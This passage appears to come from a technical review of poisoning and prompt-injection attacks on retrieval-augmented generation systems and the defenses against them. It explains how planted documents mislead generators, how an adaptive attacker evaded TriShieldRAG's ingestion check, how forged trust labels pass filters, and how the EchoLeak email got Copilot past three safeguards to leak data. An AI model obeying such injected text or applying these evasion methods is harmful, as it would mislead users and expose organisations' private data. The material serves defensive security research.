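Against black-box PoisonedRAG, adding five honest texts worked better than any defense except TrustRAG, and it required no detection. The added texts begin with the target question word for word, as the attacker's do, so they compete with the planted texts for places in the results. An operator could do this for the most important questions, such as the parental leave rule, but would have to know them in advance. Ordinary honest documents that don't repeat the question would probably help less.

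TrustRAG was the best defense in the original store but did badly in the stores with added correct texts. Under black-box PoisonedRAG, its filter flagged 3 percent of harmless retrieved texts in the original store, 94 percent with five correct texts added per question, and 99 percent with 30. A language model wrote the added texts, and those for the same question all began the same way, so they formed the kind of tight group that TrustRAG deletes. With 30 added texts per question, the system answered 89 percent of the attacked questions correctly without a defense and 73 percent with TrustRAG.

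#### Other ways of building the system

The benchmark ran the same attacks on six more elaborate RAG designs, and most were about as vulnerable as the basic one. A design called FLARE was an exception. Attacks meant to produce a false answer succeeded on 4 to 12 percent of Natural Questions targets in FLARE, compared with 51 to 97 percent in the basic system.

FLARE has the model answer from memory first and retrieves documents only if the model assigns its answer a low probability. It is safer largely because it retrieves documents less often, and it has the same weakness as other defenses that rely on memory. In the store with 30 added correct texts per question, FLARE answered 75 to 78 percent of the questions correctly, while the basic system answered 89 percent correctly under black-box PoisonedRAG and 97 percent under some other attacks.

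FLARE's result seems to come from its test of the model's own confidence. The benchmark credits adaptive retrieval, meaning that the system decides for each question whether to search, but its own figures show that this explanation is too general. Adaptive-RAG also skips retrieval for some questions, yet the attacks succeeded on 45 to 97 percent of its targets. Its classifier uses only the question, and a question such as "What is the area of an NBA court?" may look as if it needs a search even when the model knows the answer.

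Attacks were also weaker in multi-turn conversations. According to the benchmark, this is because the system rewrites the last question before searching, so the question no longer matches the wording the attacker prepared for as closely. But deliberately paraphrasing single questions gave almost no protection. Another possible reason is that the generator also received the earlier turns. A language model wrote those turns with access to the correct answer, so they may have contained useful facts.

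### A single planted document

Most of these experiments gave the attacker several documents per question, which favors CleanBase and TrustRAG's filter because both look for groups of documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced CorruptRAG (2025), an attack that can succeed with one document.

To measure how much competition a planted document faces, the paper first counted how many of the top five texts were relevant for 50 Natural Questions queries when there was no attack. Most queries had fewer than three, so an attacker with five documents easily outnumbers the relevant texts. CorruptRAG plants only one document, so it tries to discredit the others by presenting the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. In the basketball store example, the planted page would acknowledge that many sources give 4,700 square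 feet and claim that newer measurements give 5,000. The paper reports that the attack keeps a high success rate against four defenses.

CorruptRAG is also among the attacks in the 2025 benchmark, where TrustRAG cut the success rate of its CorruptRAG-AK version from 88 to 4 percent. That result looks like good news for filters against lone documents, but the benchmark's retrieval scores suggest that it planted about five texts per question for this attack too. The score, F1, combines the share of the results that is planted with the share of the planted texts that the system retrieved. If the attacker plants one text and the system retrieves it among five, these shares are 0.2 and 1, so

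$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

The benchmark reports 0.95 for CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, which is possible only if planted texts filled nearly all five places. Its CorruptRAG results therefore show how defenses handle several documents of this type, but not how they handle just one.

*DenialRAG* (August 2026) did test that case. The attacker can add only one document of at most 100 words and knows nothing about the retriever, the generator or the defense. The study tested its own attack and four earlier single-document attacks, including CorruptRAG, on three question collections and eight generators from four companies. In tests of the new attack's components, denying the correct answer contributed most to its success.

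The study tested five defenses, all those in the 2025 benchmark except the filters on perplexity and vector length. Each reduced attack success in some settings but left some attacks working in others. Results depended heavily on the generator. AstuteRAG's, for example, differed greatly between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The strongest attack also varied by generator. An operator who changes the generator can't assume that an earlier test of a defense against one attack still holds.

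The scoring rule may overstate the remaining attack success rate, because *DenialRAG*, like Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful whenever the response contains the attacker's answer, even if the response rejects it. The overstatement could be especially large for InstructRAG, which encourages the model to discuss doubtful evidence.

#### What one document does to each kind of defense

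CleanBase can't detect a lone poisoned document. Jin and colleagues reply that planting fewer documents weakens the attack, which was true of PoisonedRAG. Their argument is less convincing for DenialRAG, which was designed to work with one document and succeeded on 89 percent of Natural Questions targets with Mistral 7B as the generator.

Against a single poisoned document, TrustRAG has to rely mainly on comparing retrieved text with the model's own knowledge. Signature checks and classifiers that read each document separately perform the same against one poisoned document as against five. RobustRAG should do better against one than against five, but the count of relevant texts in the CorruptRAG study suggests that many questions have only one or two honest documents to outvote the poisoned one.

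GRADA, which favors documents that agree with each other, did well against a lone document in its own tests. But a page that mentions 4,700 to deny it shares more words with the honest pages than one that mentions only 5,000, so it could receive some of the support that GRADA gives to honest documents. *DenialRAG* did not test GRADA, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Attack types and stages

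The table below combines these comparisons with the experiments on individual stages from earlier sections. "Measured" means an experiment tested a defense at that stage against that kind of attack, "inferred" means the conclusion follows from how the defense works, and "untested" means there is neither a result nor a clear reason to expect one. A strong result applies to the defense named or the best one tested, and to attackers who did not adapt to it.

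The embedding column is the hardest to compare with the others because neither Jin and colleagues nor the 2025 benchmark included RAGPart or RAGMask. The main tests of those defenses measured whether the system retrieved planted documents but didn't check the final answers.

| Attack | Before indexing | Embedding | Search results | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible command | Measured: strong, though PromptGuard flags many harmless documents | Measured: changing the similarity measure makes little difference | Measured: strong on some collections, weaker with GRADA on HotpotQA | Measured: partial |
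| Text hidden from readers | Measured: partial, depending on where the text is hidden | Inferred: no help, because the formatting is gone | Inferred: no better than for visible text | Measured: requiring citations helps when added to cleaning |
| Several similar documents with a false fact | Measured: strong with CleanBase | Inferred: weak when the documents are on the right subject | Measured: strong with TrustRAG | Measured: partial with RobustRAG, weak with InstructRAG |
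| Documents tuned against the retriever | Measured: CleanBase ranges from strong to weak between stores | Measured: strong at keeping them out of the results | Measured: strong with TrustRAG and GMTP | Measured: partial |
| One fluent document with a false fact | Measured: CleanBase fails; signatures stopped outsiders in a small test | Measured: no clear benefit from training the retriever on poison | Measured: strong with GRADA, weak with grouping alone | Measured: varies with the generator and the number of honest documents |
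| Harm split across several documents | Inferred: checks on single documents miss it | Untested | Measured: weak to partial | Inferred: reading documents separately blocks it but hurts questions that need several |

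## Whether stacked defenses fail together, and when an early check gives false assurance

No defense in the comparisons so far stopped every kind of attack, so an operator may want to use several at once, an approach called defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. The value of a stack therefore depends on how often all its defenses fail together, which few people have measured. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends using layers, but nobody says how much each one helps.

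### What independence is worth

Suppose one check reads each new document, another compares the search results and another examines the answer. Each misses 20 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8 percent. Three mediocre checks add up to a very good one. The result could be even better if each check were designed to catch what the others miss, because then no attack might get past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, 20 percent still get through, and two of the checks add nothing except cost.

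*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens the user's message, gives retrieved text less authority than the operator's instructions, and audits the answer. The paper reports that this system cut the attack success rate from 71.4 to 11.3 percent, while the best single-layer defense left it at 38.6 percent. Part of this gain comes from the layers covering different attacks rather than making independent errors. Some attacks arrived in users' messages and others in retrieved documents, and a screen that reads only messages misses every attack in a document.

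Stacking defenses can also limit the damage from attacks that get through. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to make a model reveal secrets. Each defense that depended on the model's own behavior eventually allowed a leak with a severity of 0.9 or higher. A stack of such defenses also leaked, but its worst leak in 5,000 attacks had a severity of 0.10.

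#### Partly shared errors

Most real stacks probably fall between full independence and complete overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that read the same input. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

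If two checks each miss 20 percent of attacks, the share that gets past both is 4 percent when the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0, 12 percent when *r* is 0.5, and 20 percent when *r* is 1. In a test of seven safeguards against jailbreaks, much of the overlap in misses came from some harmful requests being easier to get past any safeguard.

Planted documents could behave in the same way. Suppose a tenth of them are fluent, isolated falsehoods that no check in the stack can detect, and each check misses one in nine of the rest. Tested alone, each check still misses 20 percent. Together, the three miss

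$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10 percent instead of 0.8 percent. An operator who tests the checks one at a time can't tell these cases apart. And an attacker who learns which documents get through can stop writing the other kinds, after which the stack catches nothing.

### A three-layer defense and an attacker who adapts

*TriShieldRAG*, from July 2026, tested a defense designed so that an attacker would have to beat three different checks.

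- **Ingestion check.** Each document gets scores between 0 and 1 for repetitive wording, suspicious patterns and distance from the store's average embedding. The check blocks a document if its combined score reaches 0.5.
- **Trust ranking.** Each retrieved document gets a score based on its source, the words it shares with the other retrieved documents, and its similarity to the question. The system drops documents that score below 0.35.
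- **Vote.** Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 answer from the remaining documents, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If all three disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, searches once more and accepts the result of a second vote.

The study used the planted documents that Zou and colleagues released for PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 questions per collection. The basketball question is one of the 100 from Natural Questions. The system retrieved five documents per question. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, over four trials on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA.

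| Defense | Natural Questions: original attack | Natural Questions: adapted attack | HotpotQA: original attack | HotpotQA: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 56 | 89 | 86 |
| Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77 | 56 | 85 | 85 |
| All three checks | 1 | 62 | 10 | 85 |

The stack nearly eliminated the original attack on Natural Questions, but the ingestion check accounted for almost all of the reduction. It blocked planted documents on 99 of the 100 questions, only because each document contained the target question word for word, which gave it a pattern score of exactly 0.5. If the rule had required a score above 0.5, every document would have passed.

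The adaptive attacker left out that feature and kept the false passages unchanged. All 500 documents for each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO then passed the ingestion check, with scores between 0.10 and 0.31 on Natural Questions. The trust ranking and the vote did not make up for this. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded more often with the full stack than with no defense. On HotpotQA, the two success rates differed by one point.

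With no defense (the top row of the table), the adapted attack succeeded on 56 percent of Natural Questions targets and the original on 79 percent, probably because a copy of the question helps a document rank highly. This contradicts the study's claim that adapting has no downside for the attacker. An attacker facing an undefended system would choose the original, so the stack lowered the success rate of the attacker's better option from 79 to 62 percent. That is a real benefit, but a small one for three checks. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 89 to 85 percent.

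It is less certain whether the stack makes things worse on Natural Questions. Results varied little between trials, but every trial used the same 100 questions. The undefended system also used one model, while the defended system took a vote among three. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

The defended system gave the adaptive attacker's answer more often than the undefended system on some questions and less often on others. When asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, the undefended system never gave the attacker's answer in four trials, while the defended system gave it every time. The results were reversed for a question about the general term for harmful software. The undefended system never said that a basketball court covers 5,000 square feet, but the defended system said so in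 one of four trials.

### When agreement favors the planted text

The trust ranking gives higher scores to documents that share more words with the other results. Its designers expected this to favor honest documents as long as planted ones made up less than half of the results. To test this, they varied the fraction of planted documents and measured when those documents began to outscore honest ones on shared wording.

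| Collection | Poison fraction at which planted documents overtake honest ones | Shared-wording score of honest documents with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| MS MARCO | 0.56 | 0.66 |

With five retrieved documents, one planted document gives a fraction of 0.20 and two give 0.40. The score therefore favors the attacker on Natural Questions and HotpotQA once two of the five are planted, and on MS MARCO once three are.

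The threshold is often below one half because documents written to support the same false claim repeat the same names and phrases, so they raise one another's scores more than independent pages do. MS MARCO differs because its honest documents are short web snippets full of stock phrases, so they also share many words.

The study tried to predict the threshold from the average word overlap among planted documents, *σ*ₚ, and among honest ones, *σ*꜀:

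$$f^* = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_p + \sigma_c}$$

The formula gives a threshold of one half if both kinds of document overlap equally, and a lower threshold as planted documents become more alike. It predicted 0.46, 0.42 and 0.51 for the three collections. The first two predictions were far from the measured values, and the study rejected the formula. An operator would therefore have to measure the threshold for each store.

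Staying below the threshold doesn't make a system safe, because the threshold applies only to the shared-wording score. A generator can base its answer on poisoned documents even when they are a minority, as Gemini 2.0 Flash usually did when Zhang and colleagues planted two of the ten documents it received.

### Three models reading the same documents

*TriShieldRAG* tested the ranking and the vote without the ingestion check by putting a chosen number of planted documents among the five that the later checks received. Each row of the table covers the same 100 Natural Questions targets.

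| Planted documents among five | Attack success (%) | Average agreement between models | Questions on which the system discarded an honest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most, at 0.96, when 99 percent of the answers were the attacker's. They come from three companies and were trained on different data, but they were all given the same five documents. When every document gives 5,000 as the area of the court, nothing in the context contradicts it, so the models all repeat it. Their agreement measures how consistent the documents are. RobustRAG avoids this problem by running the model on each passage separately.

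From zero to four planted documents, agreement generally falls as the answers get worse, so *TriShieldRAG*'s description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness isn't quite right. Agreement jumps only when the results are completely poisoned. It then reaches 0.96, almost the same as the 0.94 for clean results, so no agreement threshold can separate the two.

The last column also casts doubt on the study's explanation for the stack's poor result on Natural Questions. According to the study, the ranking places planted documents above honest ones, the models disagree, and the system then discards an honest document as the least trusted. But in this test, the system discarded honest documents mainly when little or no planted text was present, and never when planted documents were the majority. Weaker models outvoting a stronger one may explain more of the result.

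#### How far the results apply

All the tests used one retriever and one set of three models. The outlier detector, meant to measure each document's distance from the store's average embedding, was inactive because the released code never calculated that average. A working detector might have caught some of the adapted documents. By the study's formula, catching even the most suspicious of them would have required an outlier score of at least 0.58, or a cosine similarity to the average of 0.42 or less. In a store with topics as varied as basketball and shipwrecks, many legitimate documents may be that far from the average too.

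The good result against the original attack is also doubtful evidence for screening before indexing. The ingestion check searches each document for the target question, but nobody has asked that question yet at ingestion, so the experiment supplied it. A real operator could compare documents with a list of frequent questions, but planted documents aimed at any other question would avoid the penalty even if the attacker didn't adapt.

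### Layers that interfere with each other

Checks can also break one another. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defenses, alone and in combinations of up to four, on AI agents that read untrusted text while using tools. One pair marks the boundaries of outside text and restricts which tools the agent can use. A stack of four marks outside text, cleans it in two ways and checks each action the agent proposes. The table gives the results in percent.

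| | No defense | Two defenses | Four defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 80.0 | 77.5 | 5.0 |
| Success of fixed attacks | 13.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Success of attacks tailored to the whole stack | | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The four-defense stack stopped every fixed attack, but its agent could hardly do anything. Against attackers who knew the whole stack, it was no safer than the two-defense stack. The tailored attacks differed between the stacks, and each figure comes from 100 attacks, so a small difference in protection could have gone unnoticed.

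The agent failed 38 of the 40 ordinary tasks with the four-defense stack, and Chen and colleagues attribute 30 of these failures to interactions between defenses. In a separate case they traced, one defense added markers to the short title "Help me", which made it long enough for a later cleaning step to process. That step then deleted the word "Help" as if it were a command. Cleaning also sometimes deletes markers that show the model which text came from outside. In one stack of three defenses, preserving those markers lowered the attack success rate from 3.3 percent to zero. In the four-defense stack, recording where each cleaned text came from raised task completion from 5 to 35 percent, and the fixed attacks still failed.

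### Four routes to false assurance

A low attack success rate after an operator installs an early check does not prove that the whole pipeline is secure. That conclusion can be wrong in at least four ways.

#### The first layer takes all the credit

The ingestion check blocked nearly all the original PoisonedRAG documents, so very few reached the trust ranking and the vote. The attack success rate would have been close to the reported 1 percent even if both of those later defenses had been broken. RAGuard (2026) has a similar limitation. Its answer-stage layer reduced attack success to zero by itself, so Kumar and colleagues could not measure whether the trained retriever added protection.

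*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* avoids this problem by testing all eight combinations of three checks. The source check admits only chunks from documents on an approved list. The graph check compares linked facts with values taken from the official regulations. The answer check withholds an answer if a separate model can't confirm it from the cited evidence. The table shows the results, in percent, for questions targeted by an attack on the graph.

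| Checks switched on | Attack success | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Source | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| Graph | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| Answer | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 |
| Source and graph | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 |
| Source and answer | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 |
| Graph and answer | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 |

The full stack in the thesis stopped every attack, but testing it alone would not have shown what each check contributed. The source check stopped all but 2.3 percent of attacks, with 85.7 percent of answers correct. Adding the answer check, which mostly refused to answer, stopped the remaining attacks but reduced correct answers to 19.4 percent. The graph check made no measurable difference.

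The table also shows that a check's contribution depends on which other checks are on, so no single number can describe it. The source check raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 points on its own, but by 9.7 points when the other two checks were also on.

The thesis then built attacks to evade each of the three checks. With all three checks on, the source check removed every planted chunk, so the run could not test the later checks. A repeat with only the answer check on gave no sign that the attack designed to evade that check had worked, but the attacker had only one attempt and no feedback from the check.

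Scoring can also hide failures. In another test, run without the defenses, the attacker planted false notices that a regulation had changed. All 18 answers presented the attacker's value as current, but none counted as a successful attack because each also mentioned the correct value, describing it as the old rule.

#### A trust label is inherited

The trust score in *TriShieldRAG* is

$$\text{trust} = 0.45\,s + 0.35\,w + 0.20\,q$$

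where *s* is the rating of the source, *w* the shared-wording score and *q* the similarity to the question. A clean source has a rating of 1, an unknown source 0.5 and a source labeled as poisoned 0.1. If *w* and *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the possible scores are as follows.

| Source label | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.450 | 1.000 |
| Unknown | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Poisoned | 0.045 | 0.595 |

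The system drops only documents that score below 0.35, and a document with a "clean" label never scores that low. The study presents this as a guarantee for honest documents, but it also protects documents with forged labels. If an attacker got the false basketball page labeled as coming from the league, the page would stay in the results even if it shared no words with any other document.

The threshold is easy to pass with the other labels too. A document from an unknown source passes with a shared-wording score of 0.36, whatever its similarity to the question, and unpoisoned documents averaged more than 0.5 in all three collections. Even a document labeled as poisoned can pass. The experiments gave the planted documents that label, an advantage for the defense that the study calls unrealistic, and the adapted attack still succeeded on 62 percent of Natural Questions targets.

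The label does more harm if an earlier check assigns it. If a pipeline marks every document that passes ingestion as clean, a mistake at ingestion adds 0.45 to the document's trust score, so the later check fails because the earlier one did. Passing on a warning is safer than passing on an approval. In the framework by Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, the input check flags unusual messages for the output check.

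Text can also lose its label as it moves through the pipeline. In the building regulations system, the source check removed the chunks of unapproved documents but not the descriptions that a language model had already written from them for the graph. When the thesis left a genuine amendment off the approved list, the amendment's wording still reached the generator on 14 of the 16 questions examined. Planted claims reached it the same way in both cases examined. An operator who saw the document on the rejected list would wrongly assume that its content had been removed.

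#### Harmless chunks are removed

One planted chunk among five gives a poison fraction of 0.20. If a filter misses it and removes one honest chunk, the fraction rises to 0.25, which is above the threshold for Natural Questions. If the filter removes two honest chunks, the fraction rises to 0.33, which is also above the threshold for HotpotQA.

Ordinary false-positive rates are high enough to cause this. A filter with PromptGuard's average rate of 27.9 percent would remove about one of the four honest chunks. With no planted documents, the vote in *TriShieldRAG* also led the system to discard an honest document on 11 of 100 questions, because the three models had phrased the same fact differently and the system treated this as disagreement.

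A filter can avoid raising the fraction by replacing what it removes, as RAGuard (2025) and GuardRAG do with the extra documents they retrieve. Filters that run before indexing don't shrink the results, because the retriever still returns five chunks. But they can weaken the answer if the replacements are less relevant than the deleted pages.

*TriShieldRAG* warns that a fast approximate index can also raise the poisoned fraction of the results by missing honest passages. At its fastest setting, the index found 72 percent of the passages that an exhaustive search would return, and by the paper's calculation one planted document would make up about 26 percent of the results. This assumes that nothing replaces the missing passages. An index normally returns the next closest passages instead, which would keep the fraction at 20 percent but might not contain the answer.

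#### The text changes after the check

A check covers only the version of a document that was scanned. A page might list 4,700 square feet when the system scans it and 5,000 a week later. If the crawler updates the index without another scan, the false figure enters the index even though only the earlier version was approved. The same thing can happen inside a trusted store, as when insiders in Patil's test changed figures in passages that were already indexed.

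Cached answers have a similar problem. Many systems save answers to common questions to avoid rerunning the pipeline. *TriShieldRAG* points out that a poisoned answer stays in the cache after someone deletes the planted document. An operator could delete the false court page and confirm that search no longer finds it, and users could still get the cached answer of 5,000 the next day.

*TriShieldRAG* did not measure how often either problem occurs, but ordinary record-keeping can address both. The document hashes that Patil suggested would expose an edit made after approval. The operator can also store a list of source documents with each cached answer, so that the system deletes the answer when a source changes or disappears.

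### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how several safeguards can fail in a deployed product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and their organization's files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an email that made Copilot send them internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and privately told Microsoft, which fixed it on its servers in May. The details became public in June.

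Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

Reddy and Gujral identify three safeguards that failed:

- A classifier for injected instructions did not recognize those in the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence.
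- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not cover every form of link.
- A list of approved web addresses, meant to stop the answer page from contacting unknown sites, included a service that an attacker could misuse.

These safeguards examined the incoming text, the answer and the network connection, but they did not fail independently. An attacker who could study them one at a time could write a single email that got past them all. Miss rates measured on ordinary attacks would not have predicted this. The approved list also failed in the same way as an inherited trust label, because the approval of a service run by Microsoft extended to whatever passed through it.

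*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) attributes the flaw to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. If that is right, removing one of the three should protect a system more reliably than adding another detector. As a step in this direction, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping messages from outside senders separate from internal documents in the model's context.

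Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injected instruction causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, but Willison describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows that a safeguard can also be in the wrong place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers. Security software on the user's computer might therefore never have detected it.

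### Whether operators relax later checks

An early check could also give false assurance by changing how people behave. A team that trusts its ingestion filter might loosen later filters to reduce false alarms, or stop reviewing suspicious answers. This is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here measured it. The building regulations thesis lists practitioners' behavior among the subjects it did not examine. Several safeguards failed in the EchoLeak case, but the case does not show that Microsoft had relaxed any of them because it relied on the others.

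An operator could look for this effect in their records by comparing the later checks' thresholds, and the number of answers staff reviewed, before and after the early check went live.

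## What each placement costs

A defense uses computing time, slows answers, loses some legitimate text to false alarms, and leaves the operator to repair the damage from whatever gets through. The size of each effect depends mostly on how often the check runs and how long its mistakes last.

### One full scan or a check on every question

The Natural Questions store has 2,681,468 passages. A filter that reads five retrieved chunks per question makes as many checks as one full scan after

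$$\frac{2{,}681{,}468}{5} \approx 536{,}000$$

questions. A help desk that gets 10,000 questions a day reaches that number in 54 days, and one that gets 500 a day needs almost three years. RAGuard (2025) reads 15 texts to pass on five, so it gets there after about 179,000 questions.

Stores change, however, and so do detectors. If an operator rescans all *N* passages every *T* days and *u* passages are new or edited each day, the two approaches make equally many checks when the number of questions per day is

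$$Q = \frac{N/T + u}{k}$$

The table applies this to Natural Questions with *k* = 5. Above the number in the last column, scanning needs fewer checks.

| Full scan | Passages changed per day | Break-even questions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | none | 1,500 |
| Once a year | 1% | 6,800 |
| Every 90 days, for a new detector | none | 6,000 |
| Every 90 days, for a new detector | 1% | 11,300 |

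A company handbook is near the top of this table, while a crawl of news sites could be well below the bottom.

Checks also differ in running time. Jin and colleagues timed three detectors on the 57,638 documents of FiQA. CleanBase took 1 minute, PromptGuard 13 minutes and DataSentinel 614 minutes. At the same speeds, PromptGuard would need about 10 hours for Natural Questions and DataSentinel about 20 days. If they checked only five retrieved chunks per question, PromptGuard would add less than a tenth of a second to each question and DataSentinel about three seconds. CleanBase's time can't be scaled up this way because it compares documents with one another, and Natural Questions has 3.6 trillion pairs. CleanBase would need a fast approximate search for neighbors.

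A classifier that evaluates each chunk separately gives the same result whenever it runs, so the pipeline could check each chunk the first time it is retrieved and save the result until the chunk or the detector changes. This never takes more checks than a full scan, and it skips chunks that are never retrieved. RAGuard (Cheng et al., 2025) recomputes its perplexity scores for every question, but the scores don't depend on the question, so an operator could compute them once at ingestion and store them. Methods that compare the retrieved chunks with one another still have to run for every question.

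Changing the embedding model means re-embedding the whole store, which is fairly quick at this size. *TriShieldRAG* reports embedding about 1,000 passages per second on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, so Natural Questions would take about 45 minutes, plus a few minutes to build the index. RAGPart requires more resources because it uses ten vectors per document. With 768 four-byte numbers per vector, the store's vectors would grow from about 8 to 82 gigabytes.

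### What false alarms cost

On Natural Questions, CleanBase's false-positive rate of 1.8 percent and its miss rate of 9.6 percent against black-box PoisonedRAG mean that it removes

$$0.018 \times 2{,}681{,}468 \approx 48{,}300 \text{ harmless}, \qquad 0.904 \times 500 = 452 \text{ planted}$$

or about 107 harmless passages removed for each planted one. If nobody had attacked the store, the scan would still remove about 48,000 passages. To remove only one harmless passage per planted one, CleanBase would need a false-positive rate of about 0.017 percent.

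Having people review the flagged passages would take about 400 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewing whole groups would be quicker, since each group has at least three members and there are therefore at most about 16,000 groups.

A filter on search results with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag an average of 0.09 chunks per unattacked question. It too would have raised about 48,000 false alarms after 536,000 questions, but each would affect only one answer, though removing a harmless chunk could raise the poisoned fraction for later stages. The filter's flags are much more likely to be correct on an attacked question. If one of five chunks were planted, the filter would remove an average of 0.9 planted chunks and 0.07 harmless ones.

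Jin and colleagues tested their argument that redundant documents make up for these deletions. On 500 ordinary Natural Questions queries, the system found at least one relevant document for 52.2 percent both with and without CleanBase. The answer score, which measures how similar the embeddings of the answer and a reference answer are, fell from 79.6 to 79.0.

They then tried a harder test, with questions written from documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged.

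| Store and filter | Source document retrieved (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no filter | 94.4 | 83.7 |
| Natural Questions, CleanBase | 92.6 | 83.7 |
| Natural Questions, PromptGuard | 1.4 | 73.7 |
| SciFact, no filter | 100.0 | 87.7 |
| SciFact, CleanBase | 78.3 | 86.3 |

The Natural Questions result is less reassuring than it looks. PromptGuard flagged about 20 times as many harmless passages there as CleanBase did, so most of the sampled documents were probably PromptGuard's mistakes. CleanBase lost the source document for only about nine of the 500 questions, too few to affect the average much. SciFact has only 5,183 documents, and its percentages are consistent with a sample of 23, of which CleanBase lost five.

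The answer score also penalizes errors only lightly. PromptGuard removed nearly all the source documents in the Natural Questions sample, yet the score fell by only 10 points. Redundant documents may explain part of this, but changing a number also barely changes an embedding, so an answer of 5,000 square feet could score almost as well as 4,700.

Redundancy is a poor defense for a private store in which each fact appears only once. A company might have separate parental leave pages for three countries, written from one template and differing only in the number of weeks. Their embeddings would be nearly identical, so CleanBase could delete all three, and no other page would have the missing numbers. Contracts and product sheets have the same problem. An operator of such a store should review flagged documents before deleting them, because automatic deletion could remove the only correct answer.

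### Delay and model calls

An ordinary RAG system calls the generator once per question. Defenses at the answer stage multiply that.

- RobustRAG makes one extra call per passage, so five passages take six calls with the keyword method.
- TriShieldRAG's vote makes three calls, or six if the models disagree. With no planted text, they disagreed often enough to bring the average to about 3.3 calls.
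- Cordon-MAS makes three or four calls, according to *TriShieldRAG*, and each has to wait for the one before.

Delay and expense depend on more than the number of calls. RobustRAG can save time by running its separate calls at the same time, but Cordon-MAS can't. Each RobustRAG call also reads only one passage, so the total amount of text grows less than sixfold.

On an Nvidia RTX 4090, Jin and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds per question for a plain system, 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG and 162.9 seconds with ReliabilityRAG. The last figure seems high for a method that answers once per passage and then once more. Six calls in a row at 8.4 seconds each would take about 50 seconds, so the rest may come from the contradiction checks or from their implementation. In another study, a plain system that called GPT-4o mini over the internet answered in about 1.3 seconds, so the ratios are more useful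 than the absolute times.

Comparing chunks by their embeddings, by contrast, takes almost no compute. Ten chunks form 45 pairs, and comparing all of them using 768-number vectors takes about 35,000 multiplications. A modern processor should finish that in well under a millisecond if the vectors are already in memory. This estimate is based on arithmetic, not measurement, and excludes methods that must first embed each sentence. *TriShieldRAG* also describes the overhead of its first two checks as negligible compared with the vote.

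The study suggests saving money by running the vote only when the earlier checks leave some doubt. That could fail against the attacker who most needs stopping, because the adapted documents scored well below the ingestion check's threshold. For the vote to run on them, the operator would have to count quite low scores as doubtful.

### Recovering from a miss

Mistakes at ingestion are the easiest to reverse if the operator quarantines flagged documents instead of deleting them. A reviewer can then restore a page, provided the system kept the original file, its source, and the detector's version and score. Quarantine doesn't help with a planted page that passed the check. Somebody has to notice a wrong answer before the operator can remove it, and few users will question a plausible figure for the size of a basketball court.

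#### Tracing an answer back to the store

Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced RAGForensics in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). It starts from a user's report of a question and the wrong answer the system gave.

1. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each text pushes toward the reported answer.
3. It removes the texts that do, retrieves replacements and repeats until five texts have passed.

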